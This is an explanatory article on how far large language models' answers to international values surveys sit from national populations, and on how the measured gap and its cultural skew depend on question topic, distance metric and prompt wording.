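# How the gap between AI models and national populations varies by survey topic

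## How a model's survey answers are compared with a country's

In values surveys, research organisations ask representative samples of people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. Social scientists use the answers to compare countries and to track how opinions change over decades. In recent years, researchers have also put the questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and measured how far each model's answers are from those of different populations.

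The model-population gap is the distance between a model's answer to a survey question and the answers of one country's population to the same question. A model's gap is usually larger with some countries than with others, and this unevenness is its cultural skew. The skew appears to depend on the question domain, such as religion, gender roles or economic policy.

### The surveys

Much of this research takes its human answers from three surveys. The World Values Survey (WVS), an academic programme that has run seven waves since 1981, has the widest reach. In the seventh wave, 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories took part, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* record from GESIS, a German social science archive. The WVS requires a random sample of adults, aged 18 and over in most countries, and aims for 1,200 respondents per country, or 1,000 where the population is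 below two million.

The European Values Study (EVS) is the European counterpart of the World Values Survey (WVS). It covered 36 countries and 59,438 people in the same period. The two surveys share a core set of questions, so researchers can merge the answers into one file, the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, with 156,658 respondents from 92 countries and territories. Ten countries, including Germany and Russia, ran both surveys. The shared questions cover topics such as the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

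The European Social Survey (ESS) is a separate survey, limited to Europe and a few neighbours such as Israel. It interviews a new random sample of residents every two years, and its eleventh round, from 2023 and 2024, covers 31 countries, according to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 data now available* (2025). Each interview lasts about an hour.

The table gives one question from each of several domains. The WVS wordings come from the World Values Survey master questionnaire, and the authority item comes from the European Social Survey's *ESS Round 11 Source Questionnaire* (2024).

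| Domain | Question | Answer scale | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | How important is God in your life? | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | WVS |
| Sexuality | Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | WVS |
| Gender roles | Should men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce? | Five steps from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" | WVS |
| Authority | Are obedience and respect for authority the most important values for children to learn? | Five steps from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" | ESS |
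| Economy | Should incomes be more equal, or should individual effort bring greater rewards? | 1 (more equal) to 10 (greater incentives) | WVS |
| Fact | Which of France, China and India has no permanent seat on the UN Security Council? | Three options, one correct | WVS |

Small differences between survey scales matter when a model answers the questions. A scale from 1 to 10 has no middle number, so a WVS respondent who wants the middle must choose 5 or 6. The ESS often uses 0 to 10, where 5 is the midpoint. Five-step agreement scales include "neither agree nor disagree", but some WVS items omit that option. For example, the question of whether men make better political leaders than women has four options, all of which express agreement or disagreement. WVS interviewers are also instructed never to read out "don't know", and they record it only if the respondent volunteers it.

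The human answers are also older than the models. WVS fieldwork took place in the United States in April and May 2017, and in India in June and July 2023. The survey method also varied by country. Japanese respondents returned their questionnaires by post, Canadians filled theirs in online, and most other countries used interviewers. The ESS is changing its method too. The European Social Survey's *Data Collection* describes a twelfth round in which half of each national sample meets an interviewer and half completes the questionnaire alone, on the web or on paper. From the thirteenth round, in 2027 and 2028, everyone will complete it alone. Self-completion tends to draw in younger and more educated people, so a country's average may shift slightly in later comparisons even if no one there has changed their mind.

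### GlobalOpinionQA and the claim about domains

The first comparisons with language models used American polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA and used it to compare models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with 353 from the seventh WVS wave and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys.

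The researchers tested a single Anthropic model. Each prompt contained a question and its options and ended with the opening words of an answer, so that the natural next character was the letter of an option. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers used the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on as the model's answer distribution and compared them with the shares of people in each country who chose each option.

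When the questions were asked in English without naming a country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues described this as a tilt towards WEIRD populations, psychologists' term for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. When the prompt asked how someone from a named country would respond, the answers moved towards that country's, sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect, but later evidence casts doubt on that result. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested newer models in eight languages, using the surveys' own translations. They found that using the local language brought answers closer to the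 country's in over 82% of their comparisons.

GlobalOpinionQA sorts its questions by topic. Durmus and colleagues had the model assign each question to one of 17 categories, including religion, gender and the economy. Most fell under politics or under particular regions and countries. But the researchers scored countries on all the questions together and did not publish a separate gap for each topic. Their work therefore leaves open whether, as people now often claim, cultural skew in such models is largest on religion, sexuality, gender roles and authority, and smaller on economic policy and matters of fact.

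### Two ways to measure distance

The simpler measure takes the difference between two answers and divides it by the length of the scale:

normalised difference = |m − h| / (highest option − lowest option)

Here m is the model's answer and h is the country's mean. Suppose a model answers 8 on a ten-point scale for whether homosexuality is justifiable, and a country's mean is 5. The gap is 3 out of a possible 9, or 0.33. On a five-point scale, a gap of 3 would be out of a possible 4, or 0.75. Dividing by the largest possible gap converts every gap to a number from 0 to 1, so researchers can average across questions with different scales.

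A mean can hide a great deal, however, and many researchers prefer to compare whole distributions. The usual tool is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write p for the model's share on an option, q for the country's share on the same option, and a for the average of the two. Then, summing over the options,

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/a) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/a)

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For example, if a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question and a model always answers yes, the average of the two distributions is 75% yes and 25% no, and the divergence is 0.31.

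Published similarity scores need some care because studies calculate them differently. Durmus and colleagues subtracted the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, from 1. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) subtracted the divergence itself from 1 in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. In the yes-or-no example, the first method gives a similarity of 0.44 and the second gives 0.69 for the same answers.

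Jensen-Shannon divergence also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country chooses "agree strongly", a model that always answers "agree" scores as badly as one that always answers "disagree strongly". Liu and colleagues avoided this by using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. They divided this distance by the number of options minus one. When each distribution has all its answers on a single option, the result equals the normalised difference.

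A real survey question shows how far the measures can disagree. In the American data for 2017 from the World Values Survey (2024), 15.7% of respondents rated the importance of God at 1, the lowest value, about 39% chose 10, and the rest chose numbers in between. The unweighted mean is 6.7. The table shows how two imaginary models, one that always answers 7 and one that always answers 10, score against these Americans, with lower scores meaning a closer match.

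| Model's answer | Normalised difference from the mean | Normalised Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Always 10 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The model's answer of 7 is almost identical to the American mean, but its divergence from the American distribution is large because only 6% of Americans chose 7. Both results are valid, since the mean summarizes the country as a whole and the divergence measures how well the model reproduces the spread of individual answers. However, the example is a religious question, where opinion may cluster at both ends of the scale. A researcher who compares religion with economics will therefore partly be comparing the shapes of the two distributions.

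Some researchers compare rankings instead of measuring distance. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, reduced each topic to the share of people in favour and checked whether model and country rank the topics in the same order. A model can score well on this test while overstating support for every topic. Rystrøm and colleagues also compared countries with one another, and most of the correlations lay between 0.7 and 0.95, because countries agree on a good deal, such as which things are widely acceptable. A score averaged over a whole questionnaire will therefore tend to put near and distant countries fairly close together, so researchers have to look for the larger differences in particular questions.

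### Average gap and cultural skew

A model can be far from every country and show no skew, or close to most of them and show a lot. A little algebra separates the two. Let m be the model's answer to a question, h_k the mean answer in country k, and h̄ the average of the country means. Then

average of (m − h_k)² = (m − h̄)² + variance of the h_k

Each gap between the model and a country can be split into the model's distance from the overall average and the country's distance from that average. Squaring the gaps produces cross terms, which cancel across countries because the countries' deviations from their average add up to zero. This leaves one part that depends on the model's answer, m, and a second part, the between-country spread, which measures how much the countries differ from one another and does not depend on m.

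In an invented example, three countries have means of 3, 6 and 9 on a question about religion, and a model answers 3. The gaps are 0, 3 and 6. Their average is 3, and the average of their squares is 15, of which 9 is the model's squared distance from the overall mean and 6 comes from the spread of the country means. On a question about taxes, the same countries have means of 5, 6 and 7, and the model again answers 3. The gaps are 2, 3 and 4. Their average is still 3, but the average of their squares falls to about 9.67 because the spread contributes only 0.67.

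So the same model has equal average gaps on the two questions but different skews. On religion, it agrees exactly with one country and is 6 steps from another. On taxes, it is moderately far from all three countries.

A model that gives the same answer for every country will therefore generally show more skew on questions where countries disagree more, whatever its opinion. If it had answered 9 on both questions, the gaps would have been 6, 3 and 0 on religion and 4, 3 and 2 on taxes. The skew on each question would have been the same as before, but the model would have been closest to a different country. An exception is a model whose answer falls midway between two opposed groups of countries. If half the countries average 3 and the other half 9, a model that answers 6 is equally far from all of them.

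Attitudes to homosexuality vary widely, even within Europe. Equaldex's *Full Survey Results*, a tabulation of ESS data, puts agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish at 96.1% in Iceland and 63.9% in the Czech Republic. A model that always agrees would be 4 points from Iceland and 36 from the Czech Republic, even if its training data contained no Icelandic text.

Two questions from GlobalOpinionQA show the opposite of what the usual claim predicts, with skew on an economic question but not on one about sex. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. Some 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy, so the model was about twice as far from Russia as from the United States. Yet in the decomposition, roughly nine-tenths of the average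 squared gap with these three countries comes from the model's distance from their average, and only a tenth from the countries' disagreement with one another. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. About 31% of Americans and 31% of Russians chose that answer, so the gap on that option is about 30 points for both countries, with no skew between them. Durmus and colleagues picked these questions to illustrate other points, and two questions are too few to show how domains differ.

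Jian and colleagues measured skew as a single number, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across 59 countries divided by its mean accuracy. If accuracy is 1 minus the normalised difference on a ten-point scale, the invented religion question scores 0.41 on this index and the tax question 0.14. They also reported average accuracy, because a model that is equally inaccurate for every country would look ideal on the index alone. In their experiments, they told each model whom to imitate, by country and by traits such as age and income. The model could then answer differently for each country, so differences between countries no longer automatically produced skew. They still found skew, with models simulating wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately.

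Liu and colleagues dealt with the spread differently, using each country's closeness to the average human answer as a benchmark for the model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched the United States and Chile almost equally well, with scores of 0.897 and 0.895 out of 1. But Chile is closer still to the average human answer, so by this standard the model falls short on Chile but not on the United States. It also falls short on Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. These countries' distance from the world average therefore cannot fully explain their gap with the model. A fair test of the claim about domains needs a separate benchmark of this kind for each domain. Without one, a finding of greater skew on religion may only reflect that countries differ more about religion.

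### Replies that take no position

All of these measures require an answer, and models do not always give one. A model refuses when it declines to pick any of the offered answers. A hedged answer sets out several views, or stays neutral, without taking a position. A midpoint answer picks the middle of the scale, which may express a moderate view or avoid giving any view. Coverage is the share of questions for which researchers could get a usable answer from the model's replies.

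People also avoid questions, though on many items they rarely do. In the 2017 survey, 18 of the 2,596 Americans gave no answer about the importance of God. Evasions are harder to identify in models. On sex between unmarried adults, the model of Durmus and colleagues chose "depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it had no personal beliefs on such issues. A scorer who looks only at the letter counts that as an ordinary opinion, while one who reads the whole reply would probably call it a hedge. The prompt also matters. Durmus and colleagues used a forced choice, which required the model to select one of the offered answers. On some WVS questions those answers included "don't know", which interviewers had never read out to the human respondents.

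## The Economist's test of 25 models on the World Values Survey map

In June 2026, The Economist asked 25 AI models questions from the World Values Survey and plotted the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which shows each country as a single point. Almost all the models were on the same side of the map as the rich Western democracies, and two were beyond Sweden, at the edge of the human range. This seems to support the claim that models are far from much of the world on religion, sexuality and authority, though the map uses only ten items, which political scientists chose because they separate countries well.

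### The two axes and the ten items

The map's two dimensions come from a comparison of countries that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart made in the 1990s, using more than twenty survey questions about politics, economic life, sexual behaviour and other topics. The dimensions accounted for over half of the differences between countries, according to Inglehart and Welzel's *Exploring the Unknown* (2005). The same two dimensions appeared again in the next round of surveys, which added 23 countries.

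The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People in traditional societies tend to be religious and patriotic, to value family ties and deference to authority, and to reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Near the survival end, people put economic and physical security first, trust others less and are less tolerant of foreigners and gay people. Near the self-expression end, they care more about quality of life and personal freedom. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) sums up the vertical axis as the role of religious doctrine in a society and the horizontal one as people's freedom from obligations to their kin.

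Researchers now use ten items to place countries on the map, five mainly for each axis. *Inglehart's values*, from the Swedish Institute for Futures Studies, lists them as follows, with wording shortened.

| Axis | Item | Answers offered | Secular or self-expressive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Importance of God | 1 to 10 | Low |
| Vertical | Is abortion justifiable? | 1 to 10 | High |
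| Vertical | National pride | Four steps | Not proud |
| Vertical | Greater respect for authority in future | Good thing, bad thing, don't mind | Bad thing |
| Vertical | Qualities children should learn | Choices from a list | Independence and determination, not obedience and religious faith |
| Horizontal | Happiness | Four steps | Very happy |
| Horizontal | Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | Have done |
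| Horizontal | Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 to 10 | High |
| Horizontal | Trust in most people | Can trust, or need to be very careful | Can trust |
| Horizontal | Most important aims for the country | Two of four | More say in government and free speech, not order and stable prices |

### From ten answers to a point

The conversion has three steps, which Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) set out in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*. First, the researchers standardise each answer, because the items have different scales:

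standardised answer = (answer − average of all respondents) / standard deviation of all respondents

Next, they multiply the ten standardised answers by one set of weights and add them up to get a first score, and do the same with another set to get a second. The weights come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of questions along which respondents differ most. Finally, they rescale the two scores to match the published map:

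horizontal position = 1.81 × first score + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × second score − 0.01

A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' positions in each survey, averaged again across the surveys from 2005 to 2022. Among individual respondents, the two scores capture only 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so two people with very different answers can share a position.

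A country's point on the map averages the answers of thousands of people who disagree, while a model may give the same answer every time. Suppose that respondents worldwide average 4 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, with a standard deviation of 3. A tolerant country with an average of 8.5 has a standardised score of 1.5. A model that always answers 10, the top option, scores 2, which a country could reach only if every respondent did the same. A model can therefore be placed beyond Sweden on the map with answers that many individual Swedes would give.

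### Where the 25 models fell

The Economist tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba. All but one fell in the self-expression half of the map, according to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, an Italian news report on the test. Only two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, fell beyond Sweden. Many models' answers were more secular and more favourable to civil rights and environmental causes than those of the average respondent in any surveyed country. No model came close to the values of Latin American or African countries.

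A developer's nationality poorly predicted its models' positions. Of the two models beyond Sweden, one came from an American company and the other from a Chinese company. Tunguz (2026), an investor who reproduced the chart in a blog post, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 were almost in the same place, while DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the models' range on the vertical axis.

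Il Post describes Grok 4.2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most conservative model in the test and the only one to deny that stricter controls on buying guns could make the United States safer. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes The Economist at length, reads the chart by eye as showing Grok well towards self-expression but more traditional than nearly all countries. Grok looks less unusual in other tests. When the Washington Post asked it about American politics, it gave left-leaning answers in 40% of cases and right-leaning ones in 33%.

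The exception on the horizontal axis was Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie rated God as extremely important, expressed great pride in British citizenship, and gave more weight to law and order than any frontier model did. It was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. Its answers suggest that the training text can shift a model on religion and nation, two of the subjects usually said to show large gaps. No one put these questions to a representative sample of Britons in 1930, so it is impossible to say how well Talkie matches the people of its period.

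### The earlier test with GPT models

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already placed five OpenAI models on the map, together with 107 countries and territories. Their prompts told the model that it was "an average human being", "a typical person", "a world citizen" or something similar, then gave the question and asked for only the answer. They averaged each model's positions across ten such phrases, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could try more than one. They measured the straight-line distance on the map from each model to each country. The table shows some of the shortest and longest distances.

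| Model | Near countries | Far countries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19), Moldova (4.17) |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) |

On the map, GPT-4o was about twenty times as far from Jordan as from Finland, and its average distance from a country was 2.42. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but their positions varied more on the vertical axis and showed no trend from older to newer models. Naming a country in the prompt shortened most of the distances.

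The lean towards the West extends beyond OpenAI's commercial models. Eren and colleagues repeated the procedure with five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and concluded that the earlier findings extend to them. The lean also persisted under quite different prompts in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for which Eren, Brennen and colleagues told the same five models to answer as people in 234 occupations. Most groups of occupations stayed on the self-expression side, many of them near Protestant Europe. Auditors and insurance specialists moved towards the secular end, and religious occupations towards the traditional end, but the answers never spread across the map as countries do.

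### Why the map cannot compare domains

The map's ten items cover some of the domains in the usual claim thoroughly and others barely at all. Importance of God, abortion, homosexuality and respect for authority each have their own item, and the list of children's qualities includes obedience and religious faith. No item covers gender roles; the World Values Survey question on whether men have more right to a scarce job is not part of the map. Taxes, welfare, income equality and state ownership are also missing. In the closest thing to an economic question, respondents rank four national aims: fighting rising prices, order, free speech and a say in government. Their rankings show how much priority they give to inflation, but not how they think an economy should be run.

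The choice of items also makes skew more likely, because skew tends to grow with the spread between countries and these items separate countries unusually well. The skew on the map is real, but some skew was almost certain with these questions. Without a comparable set of economic questions, the map cannot show that gaps are smaller on economic topics.

A country's position on the map is also related to its wealth. In Inglehart and Welzel's analysis, economic factors alone explained 76% of the differences between countries on the horizontal axis and 33% on the vertical axis, though much of the 76% overlaps with what cultural heritage explains. So a model whose answers place it far towards self-expression will usually have rich countries as its nearest neighbours, whatever caused those answers.

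The Economist covered economics in another part of its investigation, but only in an American setting. It gave the models questions from the VOTER Survey, a recurring poll of American voters, and used a version of the political scientist Lee Drutman's method to place them on an economic and a social scale. Most models leaned left. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only conservative model on social questions, and all the others favoured affirmative action for women and minorities. The Grok models were nearer the centre on economic questions but as liberal as the rest on social ones. A chart in the article compares the models with people who voted in 2020. According to Why Evolution Is True, it places every model closer to Biden's voters than to Trump's, with many well to the left on both scales.

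If that reading is right, many models are some way from the average American voter on economic policy too. That would weaken the idea that models differ from people mainly on religion and sex. But this comparison covers only one country. To find out whether the gap varies between countries, researchers would have to ask people in Jordan, Finland and elsewhere the same economic questions.

The models also disagreed about whether people who become very rich usually deserve their success. Grok mostly agreed that they do, on the grounds that the top 0.1% create outsized value for others. ChatGPT partly agreed but noted that wealth can be a bad measure of merit. Claude partly disagreed, citing connections, inheritance and luck, and DeepSeek disagreed outright. The models the article compared took much the same position on same-sex marriage, so a country that opposes it will be far from all of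 them, while its distance on deserved wealth will depend on the model. An average across models could hide this difference, because opposite answers about wealth would partly cancel and make the economic skew look smaller than it is for any single model.

The models do not always agree on social questions, however. ChatGPT generally agreed that schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, while Grok objected. Claude hedged by setting out both sides without choosing, so its answer would have no position on any scale.

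### How stable the positions are

A model's position on the map means little if a small change in the prompt moves it a long way. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, published in August, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested 12 models for this problem. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, several small open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. The researchers rebuilt the map using the 88 countries with complete data on all ten items.

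The Economist put each question to each model with 30 different introductions, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent, like those of Tao and colleagues, with three tones. It simply announced a survey question in the neutral version, invited the model to share its honest thoughts in the friendly one, and demanded a blunt answer in the combative one. It also repeated one neutral prompt ten times to see how much the answers changed by chance.

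The results supported the general finding, as all ten models that answered enough questions to have a position fell in the self-expression half. Their average, at 2.97 on the horizontal axis and 0.59 on the vertical, was close to the reference position of 3.35 and 0.50 taken from Tao and colleagues. Individual models varied much more, ranging on the vertical axis from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model. As in the two other tests, the models leaned towards self-expression but had no common position between traditional and secular values, which is measured mostly by the items on God, abortion and authority.

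Changing only the tone of the prompt shifted Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. The larger shift is about the same as the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the earlier test, although the two studies constructed their maps slightly differently. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models further towards self-expression and secular values, so a researcher who happened to use a combative prompt could report a stronger Western lean for the same model.

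Nguyen and Ahmad summarised the instability of each model on each question in a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over prompts) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 combinations for which the researchers could calculate it. Larger and better-known models were not necessarily more consistent. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so on two.

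| Item | Median ratio | Models above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's qualities | 0.00 | 25% |
| Respect for authority | 0.42 | 33% |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | 27% |
| Petitions | 0.81 | 50% |
| Happiness | 0.87 | 33% |
| Importance of God | 0.95 | 42% |
| Trust | 0.96 | 42% |
| National pride | 1.05 | 64% |
| National aims | 1.18 | 50% |
| Abortion | 1.38 | 55% |

The stability of answers across rewordings does not follow the survey domains neatly. The questions on homosexuality and abortion are similar and use the same ten-point scale, but answers on homosexuality are among the most stable and answers on abortion are the least stable. Individual models can still vary on a stable question. On homosexuality, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B always answered 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to 25 of 29 rewordings differed from its answer to the first prompt.

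The ratio is an imperfect measure here because its denominator reflects differences between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, small fluctuations would produce a high ratio even if every model stayed far from Jordan. The results therefore cast doubt on fine distinctions, such as whether a model is closer to Finland or the Netherlands, or which of two models is more Western. They cast much less doubt on the finding that models as a group are closer to northern Europe than to the Arab world.

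A model needs answers to all ten questions to be placed on the map, so refusals kept two models off it. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, the only model aimed at Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted a midpoint answer for AceGPT's missing one, the model landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They did not endorse this position because it depended on an answer the model had never given.

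### The question on respect for authority

The authority item asks whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something the respondent wouldn't mind. Because it asks about a change rather than how much authority anyone should have, someone in a deferential society might see no need for more, while someone who thinks respect has collapsed might welcome it without being especially obedient. The middle option is also ambiguous, since "don't mind" can express indifference or satisfaction with things as they are.

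Inglehart and Welzel describe deference to authority as a feature of traditional societies and say secular-rational societies have the opposite preference. A country's vertical position on the map also depends on the other items in that axis. Formerly communist countries tend to be more secular than their wealth would predict, and English-speaking countries, especially the United States, tend to be more traditional. A model and a country may therefore be far apart vertically because they differ on religion or national pride, even if they differ little on authority. The distances that Tao and colleagues reported combine these items, so they do not show the gap on authority separately.

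The models' answers to the question about more respect for authority varied a good deal in Nguyen and Ahmad's test. With "good thing" coded as 1, "don't mind" as 2 and "bad thing" as 3, the 12 models' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.59, so at least two models were more than a full step apart on a scale only two steps long. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gave the same answer under all 30 prompts. GPT-4o was less consistent. Its standard deviation of 0.52 over ten runs of a single prompt fits a six-to-four split between neighbouring options. AceGPT-7B gave a usable answer to only 15 of the 30 prompts. The steady median in the table therefore reflects models that mostly repeated their own answers, not models that agreed with each other. A country whose people would welcome more respect for authority could be close to one of these models and far from another, so the question gives little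 support to the idea that the models share a skew on authority.

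## Judgements of sexuality, abortion, cheating and violence in many languages

The ten items on the cultural map use several different answer scales, which makes it hard to compare subjects. In another part of the World Values Survey, respondents rate how far various acts, from divorce to bribery, can be justified, always on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The map uses the same scale for homosexuality and abortion.

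In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to judge 13 of these acts in the languages interviewers had used in each country. On sexuality and related matters, the model's judgements were closer to those of people in WEIRD countries than to those of people elsewhere. On bribery and cheating, it was stricter than people almost everywhere, with little difference between WEIRD countries and the rest.

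### From languages to countries

The 13 acts are those in both the WVS and the European Values Study. The researchers used the wording of the national questionnaires, in about 70 languages. They told the model to answer without comment and did not name a country. Where interviewers had shown people the scale on a card, the researchers wrote the numbers into the question. They asked each question ten times in each language and averaged the answers.

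Many countries ran their survey in more than one language, so the researchers weighted the model's answers accordingly:

country score = sum over languages of (share of questionnaires in that language × model's average answer in it)

In Switzerland, about 70% of the questionnaires were in German, 25% in French and 5% in Italian. If the model averaged 7 in German, 8 in French and 6 in Italian, its Swiss score would be 7.2.

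The model's answers varied a good deal between languages, and even related languages did not reliably produce similar answers. The model's answers were closest to the population's in English-speaking and Western European countries.

Since the prompt named no country, the model's scores for two countries could differ only if their languages did. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and four other Arab countries used only Arabic questionnaires, so all seven have the same model score. Spain and Mexico have nearly the same score because all of Mexico's survey and 95% of Spain's were in Spanish. Yet 53% of Spaniards but only 20% of Mexicans consider homosexuality justifiable, according to King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023), which counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable".

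Vicario and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of countries, first using people's survey answers and then using the model's. One of their main findings is that WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were generally closer together in the model's answers. Shared languages must explain part of this convergence, as with Spain and Mexico. They cannot explain all of it, because on some subjects the model's answers moved towards WEIRD values in languages that no WEIRD country uses.

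The researchers then calculated the gap for each act in each country, standardised the gaps so that acts with large ones did not dominate, and sorted the acts into four groups, putting together those whose gaps rose and fell across the same countries. The groups make sense by subject, but their patterns were bound to differ somewhat because the researchers used those patterns to form the groups.

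### Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex

On these five acts, the model's answers stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries in every language. Its gaps with WEIRD countries were fairly small, and it was more permissive than some of them and stricter than others. Its gaps with non-WEIRD countries were much larger. Vicario and colleagues attribute most of the convergence between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries to these five acts.

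The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the larger gaps. Its results section describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries, but its discussion implies the opposite by attributing the gaps to the model's closeness to WEIRD populations, who accept these acts more readily. The signs of the differences do not resolve the contradiction. The appendix subtracts the model's answer from the survey average, so a negative number should mean that the model is more permissive. The results section interprets the signs this way for suicide, prostitution and the death penalty, but it calls the differences for bribery and cheating negative even though the model is stricter than people.

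The survey answers themselves are more helpful. The table uses King's College London's published figures to show the percentage of people in six countries who chose 8, 9 or 10.

| Country | Homosexuality | Abortion | Divorce | Euthanasia | Casual sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Indonesia | 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| South Korea | 3 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Brazil | 26 | 7 | 41 | 14 | 22 |
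| United States | 44 | 24 | 38 | 30 | 30 |
| Sweden | 81 | 74 | 79 | 46 | 39 |

A model that answers like a WEIRD country must be more permissive than Nigerians, Indonesians or South Koreans. If a country averages 3 and the model answers 6, the survey average minus the model's answer is −3, which matches the negative sign in the results section. The researchers most likely calculated the gap correctly and then described it with the wrong word. Nguyen and Ahmad's test of the cultural map also suggests that models are more permissive, at least on homosexuality, where GPT-4o-mini answered 10 under all 30 prompts.

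The discussion is therefore right that the model is more permissive than most non-WEIRD populations. There may be exceptions for particular acts and countries, since Brazilians accept divorce about as readily as Americans do. WEIRD populations also differ widely. Swedes are about three times as likely as Americans to consider abortion justifiable, so a model can fall within the WEIRD range and still be far from one of these two populations.

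Evidence on these subjects is thinner than it could be because some researchers avoid them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among WVS questions on which countries differ widely. It rejected those on homosexuality and abortion because models might refuse to answer, and used the one on the importance of God. Three models gave a valid number in all 31,500 replies to that question.

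### Bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims

On these four acts, GPT-4o-mini answered close to 1 in almost every language. People also condemn them, but less absolutely. Vicario and colleagues found that the model was substantially stricter than the population in most countries. In Britain, only 1% or 2% of people consider it justifiable to cheat on taxes or claim benefits falsely, according to King's College London, but a country's average can be well above 1 if many people choose 2, 3 or 4.

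If the model always answers 1, its gap with each country is the country's average minus 1. Countries that largely agree with one another will therefore have gaps of similar size, and the model will show little skew, as in the invented tax question earlier.

Countries seem to agree more about dishonesty than about sex. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) converted WVS answers to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated how much the average answers varied across 55 countries. The variance was 0.209 for homosexuality and 0.219 for sex before marriage, but only 0.015 for stealing property. On the original ten-point scale, that is a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for homosexuality and 0.55 for theft. Vicario and colleagues did not include theft among the acts they used, but it is similar to the four in this group.

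The remaining differences between countries do not follow the WEIRD divide either, because several non-WEIRD populations condemn cheating as firmly as the model does. The gap on cheating is therefore large but has no matching cultural skew. It is uncertain how this gap compares in size with the one on sexuality, because Vicario and colleagues show the results as scatterplots without an average for each group.

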